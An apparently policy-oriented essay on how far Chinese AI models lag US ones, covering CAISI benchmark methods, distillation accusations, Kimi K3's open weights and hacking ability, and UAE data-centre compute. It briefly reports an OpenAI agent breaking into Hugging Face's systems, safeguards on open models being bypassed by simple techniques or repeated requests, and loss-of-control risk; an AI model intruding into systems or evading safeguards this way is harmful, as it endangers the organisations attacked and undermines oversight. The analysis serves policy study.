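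DeepSeek has since released newer models, including V4.1-Flash in September. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports the company's claim that this model beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. DeepSeek also no longer operates on a small budget. By November 2026 it had reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15 billion, in a round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*.

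### Eight months behind, by CAISI's measure

The most careful official estimate of V4 Pro's lag comes from CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the US Commerce Department. Its method is a version of item response theory, which psychologists developed for working out the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of marks. AI models take the place of the students, and benchmark tasks take the place of the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

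p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is called the one-parameter form because tasks differ only in difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with each domain weighted equally.

The odds of solving a task (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap in ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12 times as high (3^(460/200)). Within CAISI's margins of error, the ratio could be from 10 to 16.

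The practical difference depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. On a task where V4 Pro succeeds 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.6%, a difference that would be hard to detect on most tests.

CAISI measures the gap in months by plotting each country's best released models against their release dates. V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out roughly eight months earlier.

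This method is open to objection because CAISI, a US government agency, built two of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst. These were PortBench, where V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%, and a set of hacking challenges, where it scored 32% against 71%. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench because it isn't public. But keeping tests private stops developers from training on them. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a public science test. The third test, ARC-AGI-2, measures abstract reasoning and comes from an independent foundation. V4 Pro scored 46% on it against GPT-5.5's 79%, a gap almost as large as on PortBench.

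V4 Pro's score on the hacking challenges is also partly an estimate. CAISI ran only a sample of the tasks and estimated the rest with its statistical model, so some of the data used to fit the model came from the model itself. Of the nine benchmarks CAISI reports for V4 Pro, the hacking challenges are the only cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning. If each domain had equal weight, those two would make up 40% of the result, although fitting the model to all 16 benchmarks may reduce their share.

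A single ability score also hides how a model's performance varies between kinds of task. V4 Pro beats Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests, yet its overall score is 199 points lower. Taken literally, the statistical model behind the scores implies that Opus 4.6 has three times V4 Pro's odds of success on every task, including maths. And CAISI gives all models the same token budget on a test, although V4 Pro is cheap enough that a customer could often afford to let it work for longer.

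A Chinese evaluator using different tests might well find a gap of five or six months. Finding no gap would be much harder, because DeepSeek's weakness on new software and reasoning tasks appears in tests from two separate organisations. Older results show a similar pattern. In tests that CAISI published in December 2025, the original R1 was within three points of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, but solved only 17% of the hacking tasks in Cybench, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

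### Why other estimates differ

| Estimate | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 3 to 6 months | Reasoning benchmarks that the company chose |
| CAISI, on V4 Pro | about 8 months | Public and private benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | An index of many benchmarks |
| AI Index 2026 | 2.7% | People's votes between pairs of answers |

Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese score so far and working out how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level, counting scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The 7-month figure is an average over almost three years, so it does not describe any particular model. At the end of 2025, just after DeepSeek released V3.2, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months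 old. CAISI found the same eight-month lag for V4 Pro the following April.

DeepSeek's figure is lower mainly because of the choice of tests. According to CAISI, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report make V4 Pro look about equal to American models that were two months old, though DeepSeek's own summary is more modest. Developers can unintentionally tune a model to public benchmarks, because the questions and answers circulate online and end up in training data. Many public tests are also too easy. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both score 96% on one maths competition, but harder problems could still reveal a large difference in ability.

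The AI Index's 2.7% is not comparable with any of these. It is the gap between two models' ratings, which are based on whose answers people prefer in blind comparisons. Top ratings on such scales are around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. Under the usual formula, the higher-rated model would win about 56% of the votes. The percentage has little meaning because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Voters also judge whether they like an answer, which has little to do with whether a model can break into a network or finish a day's programming.

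The shrinking percentage gaps reported in the press call for similar caution. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% by October. The gap may be closing, but a few per cent on a test near its ceiling could still mean a lag of several months. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found another new Chinese model "significantly below" the American frontier in hacking.

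All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. When an American company uses a model internally for months before selling it, the true lag is longer than the measured one. This matters most for loss of control, since a system can escape its developer's control before it is released.

### Does DeepSeek depend on American models?

Some of DeepSeek's progress may come from distilling American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and other details of the requests, and linked DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier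 models", according to Defense One (2026).

People often attribute the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, including Michael Horowitz in the Council on Foreign Relations piece, but MiniMax accounts for over 13 million and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek accounts for about 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would come to less than 0.01% of V4 Pro's training data.

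However, 150,000 exchanges could make a real difference in the last stages of training, which use small amounts of carefully chosen data. R1's starting set of worked examples numbered only in the thousands. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which could supply examples for such a set. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

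DeepSeek has denied part of this. According to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*, R1's developers said it did not learn by copying other models' reasoning, though the web pages in its training data probably included some AI-written text. Their statement was about R1 and came months before Anthropic's accusation, so it does not answer that accusation.

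It is harder to establish how much distillation contributes than whether it happened. Anthropic says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on it, and McGuire thinks it saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research. Anthropic is a competitor that supports export controls, and its post uses the finding to argue for them. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues instead that frontier outputs give a model's reasoning a good start, but that losing them would not hold Chinese developers back massively. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* says an end to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers more than the big technology companies. Fudan University sees the dispute as a sign of American unease about Chinese open models.

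Nobody has published an experiment that trains the same model with and without data from American models, which would show how much distillation helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek developed its own designs for cheaper training and for handling long inputs, and even McGuire grants that Chinese developers are largely keeping pace on efficiency. Distillation therefore probably put DeepSeek some months ahead of where it would otherwise be, but it probably doesn't explain most of DeepSeek's position.

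The answer affects the argument about two countries. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar means. They ask what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. If those developers stopped for a year and Chinese progress were mostly homegrown, a follower eight months behind would catch up before the year was over, and only an agreement with Beijing could make the pause safe. If the follower depended heavily on the leader, it would slow down too, and Washington could achieve a good deal alone.

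Dependence would therefore weaken the claim that talks with Beijing are necessary. But it would help any agreement between the two governments, because followers in other countries would also have less to copy.

Washington is trying to reduce this dependence. In April 2026, a White House memo accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, and a House committee approved a bill that would allow sanctions, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports. If these measures work, they will make it easier to see how much of China's progress is homegrown, and may also encourage China to develop more on its own.

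### Could a third state do the same?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company under Chinese law, so its success fits premise 1, that American and Chinese firms build nearly all frontier models. It also counts against the idea that the United States could manage the frontier alone. DeepSeek reportedly adapted V4 to Huawei's chips at Beijing's direction, which fits premise 4, about each government's hold over its own developers.

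DeepSeek is a problem for this argument because it needed so little compute. By the estimate above, V4 Pro's main training run would take about twelve weeks on 4,096 H800s, and clusters of that size exist well outside the US and China. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model from a Swiss public project, as having used 4,096 chips for a total of about 6 million chip-hours. Those chips were better than DeepSeek's, and the total was more than twice what V3 took. A European developer can also buy such chips legally.

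Apertus is nowhere near R1 and was not meant to be. It uses all its parameters on every token and had no comparable training in reasoning. But it shows that the chips for one training run are only a small part of what a third-state developer needs. Such a developer would also need compute for the failed experiments that the published cost leaves out, and still more to serve customers, for which DeepSeek itself ran short. It would need a team with experience of training at this scale. Nearly 200 people signed the R1 paper, and many of them had already worked on V3. It would also need a large supply of hard problems with answers that a program can check. Finally, it would need enough money to repeat all this every year, because V4 Pro took three times the compute of V3 only sixteen months later.

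A third state would also have to learn from whoever was ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the developers with the most compute came up with many of the most notable innovations. Others can try to replicate these, and DeepSeek has made that easier by publishing its methods and weights. A third state may not need illicit access to American models. Nathan Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers for other models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines has already used data from a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, to fine-tune its own.

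So a wealthy third state that made a serious effort could probably get within a year or two of the frontier, but it would have trouble getting much closer. This lowers the coverage sum only slightly. If such developers accounted for 15% of loss-of-control risk instead of 5%, the ceiling would fall from 0.76 to 0.72.

The case does more to weaken premise 3, that most of the risk comes from frontier models or large amounts of compute, at least when regulators express that premise as a compute threshold. Their usual threshold, about 10²⁶ operations, is ten times the estimate above for V4 Pro's main training run.

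## Kimi K3: what changes once model weights are published

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and so does Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online eleven days later. Before it released the weights, Moonshot could have turned customers away or withdrawn the model. Now anyone with a copy can run K3 without asking Moonshot and without the Chinese government knowing. This is mainly a problem for premise 4, about each government's control over the actors under it, because a government can control a company much more easily than everyone who has a copy of the weights.

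### Strong at coding, weaker at hacking

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 75% more than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that it came with a technical report and a modified MIT licence, which lets others download, change and deploy it. Moonshot claimed that K3 approached the performance of Anthropic's Fable (*Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, The Straits Times, 2026). K3 placed first, ahead of Claude Fable 5, in a public ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (2026) adds that it still trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

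On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. One of their two tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while the best earlier open model, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

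The other test was a simulated attack on a company network. It involved 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven.

With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%. If it is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and nobody can cut off a user who runs the model on their own machines. In a real network, failed attempts might alert defenders. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, poorly defended networks where the attacker already has a way in. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive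 Security Benchmarks* similarly found that K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models but had no verified solutions on the hardest set of challenges.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so its users get its full ability. The gap between what a criminal can do with K3 and with the American models is therefore smaller than the gap in their scores.

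The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is much better at coding than at hacking. This explanation is untested but plausible, because American services refuse many hacking requests and a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking.

Discussion in Washington was mostly about the AI race. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said "This is how you lose the AI race" and blamed American regulation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls by developing K3 on Nvidia chips. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, connects talk of a ban to the growing use of Chinese open models abroad. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) objects that everyone outside the United States would still have access. A ban could keep K3 out of American products,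 but it would do little to stop an attacker in a third country from using it against an American target.

### Why nobody can take a model back

A company that runs its own model can limit misuse by monitoring requests, blocking some of them with a separate filter, banning users, fixing weaknesses when someone finds them, or withdrawing the model. All of these controls depend on requests passing through the company's machines. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a company permanently loses them when it publishes the weights. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo it with a little further training.

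The other difficulty is that published weights can be copied. Moonshot put K3 on Hugging Face, an American website for sharing models, so the US government could have ordered the site to take it down. That would have worked only until the first few people had downloaded it, because each copy is complete and its owner can share it. K3 is large, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), but still fits on an ordinary hard drive.

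Running Kimi K3 is harder because the weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H100 chips, so a user needs about three servers with eight chips each. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts, those servers would cost around $50 an hour. This excludes most hobbyists, but a criminal group or a small state could easily pay it. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is less demanding. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes but still calls the hardware hurdle brutal for someone at home.

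Licences give the developer some legal control over published models, but mostly over large, visible companies. According to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review only for organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model as a service to others. Smaller companies are exempt, even if they host the model for thousands of customers, and a criminal would ignore the requirement.

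The two governments still have some influence over how the model is used. Few people own 24 suitable chips, so many will rent them from a cloud company, often an American one. The US government could require American cloud companies to know who their customers are and watch for abuse. But companies that rent out bare machines generally don't see what customers run on them, and customers can go to a provider in a third country.

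### How long a restriction on closed models would last

The Straits Times notes that K3's launch came a month after the US government abruptly withdrew two closed models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. If open models follow closed ones within months, such a restriction only delays wide access, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of how far open models trail the closed frontier. On the general Capabilities Index, the best open models were three months behind on average in October 2025 and four months behind from January to May 2026. The lag is longer in hacking, where UK AISI found 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The longest estimate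 is CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open model, on tests that were partly private. Neither the rise in the general lag nor the fall in the hacking lag means much, because the estimates use different tests and so few models.

The average lag also understates how long any particular closed model stays ahead. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on the general index. In Epoch AI's published data, Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April. So an open model took between six and eight months to match GPT-5, depending on how close counts as a match. The margins of error on these scores are several points wide. The average is lower because it is measured back from the open model. In April, K2.6 was only five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the next closed model above it, but it had taken more than eight months to pass GPT-5.

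The best estimate for consumer hardware dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Epoch's later work on open models has not revisited this finding, which is based on general benchmarks. Small models may take longer to match recent gains in hacking ability. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in that ability in April 2026.

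| Time after a closed model's release | Who has a model of similar ability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The developer's customers, or only those it approves | |
| 3 to 4 months | Anyone who can run or rent a large open model, for general ability | Epoch AI, 2025 and 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months | The same people, for hacking | UK AISI and Barry, 2026 |
| About 8 months | The same people, for general ability on harder and partly private tests | CAISI on V4 Pro, 2026 |
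| Up to 12 months | Owners of a good gaming computer, for general ability | Epoch AI, 2025 |

Anthropic's Mythos models give two cases to compare with the table. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to trusted defenders because it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, less than five months later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, argues that GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability.

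Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and evidence from other sources is less dramatic. Barry's estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, put it slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but behind both at exploiting them. A model can have the same kind of ability as another but use it less reliably.

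The other case is clearer. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's next model after K3 with a closed model on three new simulated networks, which have stronger defences than the earlier network. The two models did about equally well. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights five months later, in November.

A restriction on closed models alone would therefore delay wide access to new hacking abilities by roughly five to seven months. That delay still seems useful, because attackers with a later open model cannot use flaws that have already been repaired. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* seems to go too far in treating how quickly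 open models catch up as a reason to stop arguing about access to closed ones.

However, fixes take time to reach users, and a published fix can help an attacker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the interval between Mozilla publishing a fix for its Firefox browser and users receiving it. Within that interval, GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws from the fixes and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Early access still helps defenders, but it helps less when software makers publish fixes before delivering them to users.

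### Who uses Chinese open models

Moonshot ran out of computing capacity for K3 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. DeepSeek also ran out of capacity for V4 Pro. A company that cannot serve its own customers loses less by publishing the weights, since other companies can then host the model on their chips and spread its use. American export controls may thus have encouraged Chinese firms to publish weights by limiting the chips they have for selling access.

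Many of those other companies are American. According to its records, Epoch AI tested Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and GLM-4.7 through Together, two American hosting companies. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July 2026.

These examples show that foreign companies use the models for serious work, but show little about how widely. Download counts are a poor guide because a company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated testing system may download the same file every day. The counts also miss copies that people pass on privately. Researchers can ask a closed model's developer where its users live, but nobody has a full list of an open model's users. If the US and China agreed to tell each other about dangerous users, both would have little to report about people running K3 on their own machines.

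### Evidence of added risk

The evidence is strongest for hacking, and most of it concerns GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in September 2026, according to Fasano and colleagues. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues were testing a rival's product, but UK AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its work with recent open models. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply.

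Open models are also cheap to use. UK AISI calculated that a full-length attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far through the network, but an attacker could try it on 70 targets for the cost of one Opus run.

All of this evidence concerns what the models can do rather than how many attacks have occurred. To show that open weights had increased harm, researchers would have to find attacks that depended on an open model and would have failed with the tools criminals already had. That is difficult, partly because nobody can see who runs the model.

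Defenders can use open models too. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do. Both could be right about different victims. Hugging Face has the staff to turn an open model into a defence, but most of the organisations whose poorly defended networks K3 can already attack do not.

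The evidence on biological risk is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. This doesn't show that the answers would help someone make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. But publication is worse for biology than for software in one respect, because a six-month lag helps defenders much less. Software makers can repair a flaw in days or weeks, whereas a society needs years to prepare for a new pathogen.

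### Could the two governments control the decision to publish?

Defenders of the two-country argument can reasonably reply that although nobody can recall K3, a single company in Beijing decided to publish it. Perhaps ten developers publish models near the frontier, and nearly all of them are Chinese or American. If Washington and Beijing agreed to bar their companies from publishing the weights of any model above some level of hacking or biological ability, the rule would need to restrain only a handful of firms, and it would do so before copies exist.

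Such a rule would make a large difference to the coverage sum. Once a dangerous model is public, the two governments can act only on its users in their own countries, which have about a fifth of the world's people. If misuse followed population, its starting share would be 0.2 and the ceiling on coverage would be 0.64. If every dangerous model stayed closed, the ceiling would be 0.94, as calculated earlier. Control over publication could therefore raise the ceiling by up to 0.30, several times the effect of where the chips are (0.05) or of new developers in third states (0.04).

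The release dates suggest that the rule could apply between a model's launch and the publication of its weights. Moonshot waited eleven days between the two with K3, and promised the weights of K3.1 Pro within eleven days of its launch. Z.ai waited fourteen days with GLM-5.3. It used that time for extra safety evaluations, because the model had turned out better at hacking than planned, and at first gave access only to trusted partners. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 in the days between its launch and the release of its weights. A rule could lengthen this pause and give someone the power to block publication at the end of it. The testers don't currently have that power. They reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent attacks, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule four days later.

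Chinese developers are also becoming more careful about what they publish. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed data about hacking from the model's training data. It said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Alibaba has published many models but offers some newer ones, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its own service. Companies that already hold models back for commercial or safety reasons would have less to lose from a rule restricting publication.

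Moonshot's promise not to extend the absolute frontier in hacking is weaker than it sounds. Closed American models have always been ahead, so an open model can come very close to them without breaking the promise. K3.1 Pro matched June's best closed model even after Moonshot had cut its hacking data, probably because it kept its general coding skills and much of hacking is coding. A useful rule would need to set a fixed limit on the hacking ability of open models, or a fixed delay before their release after the first closed model reaches that level.

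Neither government seems ready to agree to that. President Xi has supported openness in AI, and the state newspaper China Daily's editorial *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026) connects the model with the common good in its headline. Openness wins China users and goodwill in third countries, and a ban on publication would put both at risk. But Beijing distinguishes hacking tools from open AI in general. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If publishing a general-purpose model with those skills counts as an export, these controls would give Beijing most of the legal power it would need.

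The voluntary review scheme that Trump ordered in June does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web. It therefore omits the models that nobody can withdraw after release. This gap would also weaken Washington's position in any negotiation, because Chinese officials could ask why their companies should hold back weights when American ones, such as Google with its Gemma models, face no review. Extending the scheme to open models would be a fairly small step, but making it binding would need new law, as with the other promises under premise 4.

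Developers in other countries limit how long a US–China rule could delay wide access. Mistral in France and the Swiss project behind Apertus both publish models, and neither is under US or Chinese control. By the estimate in the previous section, a determined and wealthy third state could get within one or two years of the frontier. If its developers published their models, a rule between the US and China would extend the delay before wide access from about half a year to between one and two years. The extra time would be valuable to people repairing software, but a longer delay would require other countries to join.

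A rule on new releases from American and Chinese companies would also start late, because K3.1 Pro is already in circulation and would remain so. K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the two differ mainly in further training, with much more reinforcement learning. Because the base is public, a developer in any country with enough chips and skill could attempt the same improvement and publish the result. Few could do it today, but the rule would not cover those in other countries.

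## The Abu Dhabi data centre campus: American chips on Gulf soil

A developer needs many chips to improve a published model, and the Gulf states are buying them from American companies. Their largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The campus tests premise 4, about each government's control over the actors under it, because it puts American chips on Emirati land, in buildings owned by an Emirati company.

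### What exists in December 2026

President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover ten square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity. The Emirati AI company G42 would build it, and several American companies would help run it. The plan reserved the compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers".

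The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. G42 is paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI and Oracle as the operators and Nvidia as the supplier of the GB300 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names G42 as the likely owner of those chips. On the remaining 4 gigawatts, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* quotes G42's Talal Al Kaissi as saying only that the company was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers.

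Nothing on the campus seems to be running yet. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported in December 2025 that, according to the head of the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, the first 200 megawatts would be ready in that quarter. A year later the G42 subsidiary Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for those 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was just entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment. Epoch AI still put the campus's compute at zero on 18 November, although its newest satellite image was a year old.

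| Part of the campus (each row includes the row above) | Power | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 MW | 253,000 | Built, in commissioning |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 2 million | Epoch AI expects it in January 2028 |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 20 million, very roughly | Planned for about 2030 |

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, has a similar gap between plans and capacity. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42* reports plans for about 600,000 Nvidia chips, with xAI as the first customer of a 500-megawatt data centre. The deals Humain has signed since are much smaller. In October 2026 it agreed with Nvidia to add up to 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That is about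 27,000 chips, and EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that installation would start in the last quarter of the year. In November a Saudi state fund lent Humain money for 25 megawatts' worth of chips, and lent more for grid connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

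### Where the 23 million came from

A widely copied table from TRG Datacenters, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, instead puts the UAE second in the world with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Stanford HAI's estimate of 17.1 million for the whole world at the end of 2025. Voronoi, a data graphics site, repeated the number as if the UAE already had the chips.

TRG Datacenters took its numbers from Epoch AI's survey of GPU clusters, which lists planned clusters alongside existing ones. Four of the UAE entries in Epoch AI's data account for nearly the whole total:

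- the 5-gigawatt campus, at 20 million
- Stargate UAE, at 2.5 million
- the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, at 250,000
- a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate, at 55,000

These four entries add up to 22.8 million H100-equivalents and 6.3 gigawatts, close to TRG Datacenters' figure of 6.4 gigawatts. All four were plans when Epoch AI recorded them. The total also counts the first 200 megawatts three times, in its own entry and in the two larger ones. Saudi Arabia's figure of 7.2 million H100-equivalents also comes from plans, since four planned Humain and DataVolt entries add up to exactly that number.

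Removing the double counting still leaves the UAE with about 20 million H100-equivalents. That figure is based on the campus's announced power and completion date, and Epoch AI calls it a very rough estimate. It assumes that chips installed around 2030 will do about three times as much work per watt as those for the first phase. With current chips, 5 gigawatts would power about 6.3 million H100-equivalents.

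The table's figures for the UAE look inconsistent. It lists only 188,000 chips, so each would have to match 123 H100s to supply the computing power shown, while a GB300 matches about 2.5. This is probably because Epoch AI had not recorded chip counts for the largest planned sites. The table also gives China 400,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what its companies legally owned at the end of 2025. The survey was never meant to be a full count, and Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* now marks the dataset as deprecated.

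A more defensible figure for the UAE is 340,000 to 410,000 H100-equivalents once the current projects are running. This includes 253,000 for the first phase of Stargate UAE, between 55,000 and 126,000 for Ajman depending on the chips, and about 30,000 for two smaller sites that G42 was building for Microsoft. The total leaves out Amazon's data centres and anything else Epoch AI didn't list. If the world's stock of compute kept growing at its recent rate through 2026, the UAE's share would be under 1%. The amount running today is smaller, since Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, describes the Ajman site as still awaiting delivery in December.

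### Who controls the chips

There are five main ways to control this compute, and the two governments and the host have different powers over each.

| Lever | Washington | Host government | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Decides | Can bargain | No say |
| Remote operation | Decides, through American firms | Can obstruct | No say |
| Local law | Can retaliate | Decides | No say |
| Physical seizure | Can retaliate | Decides | No say |
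| Resale of capacity | Sets the rules | Has to help enforce them | Can restrain Chinese customers |

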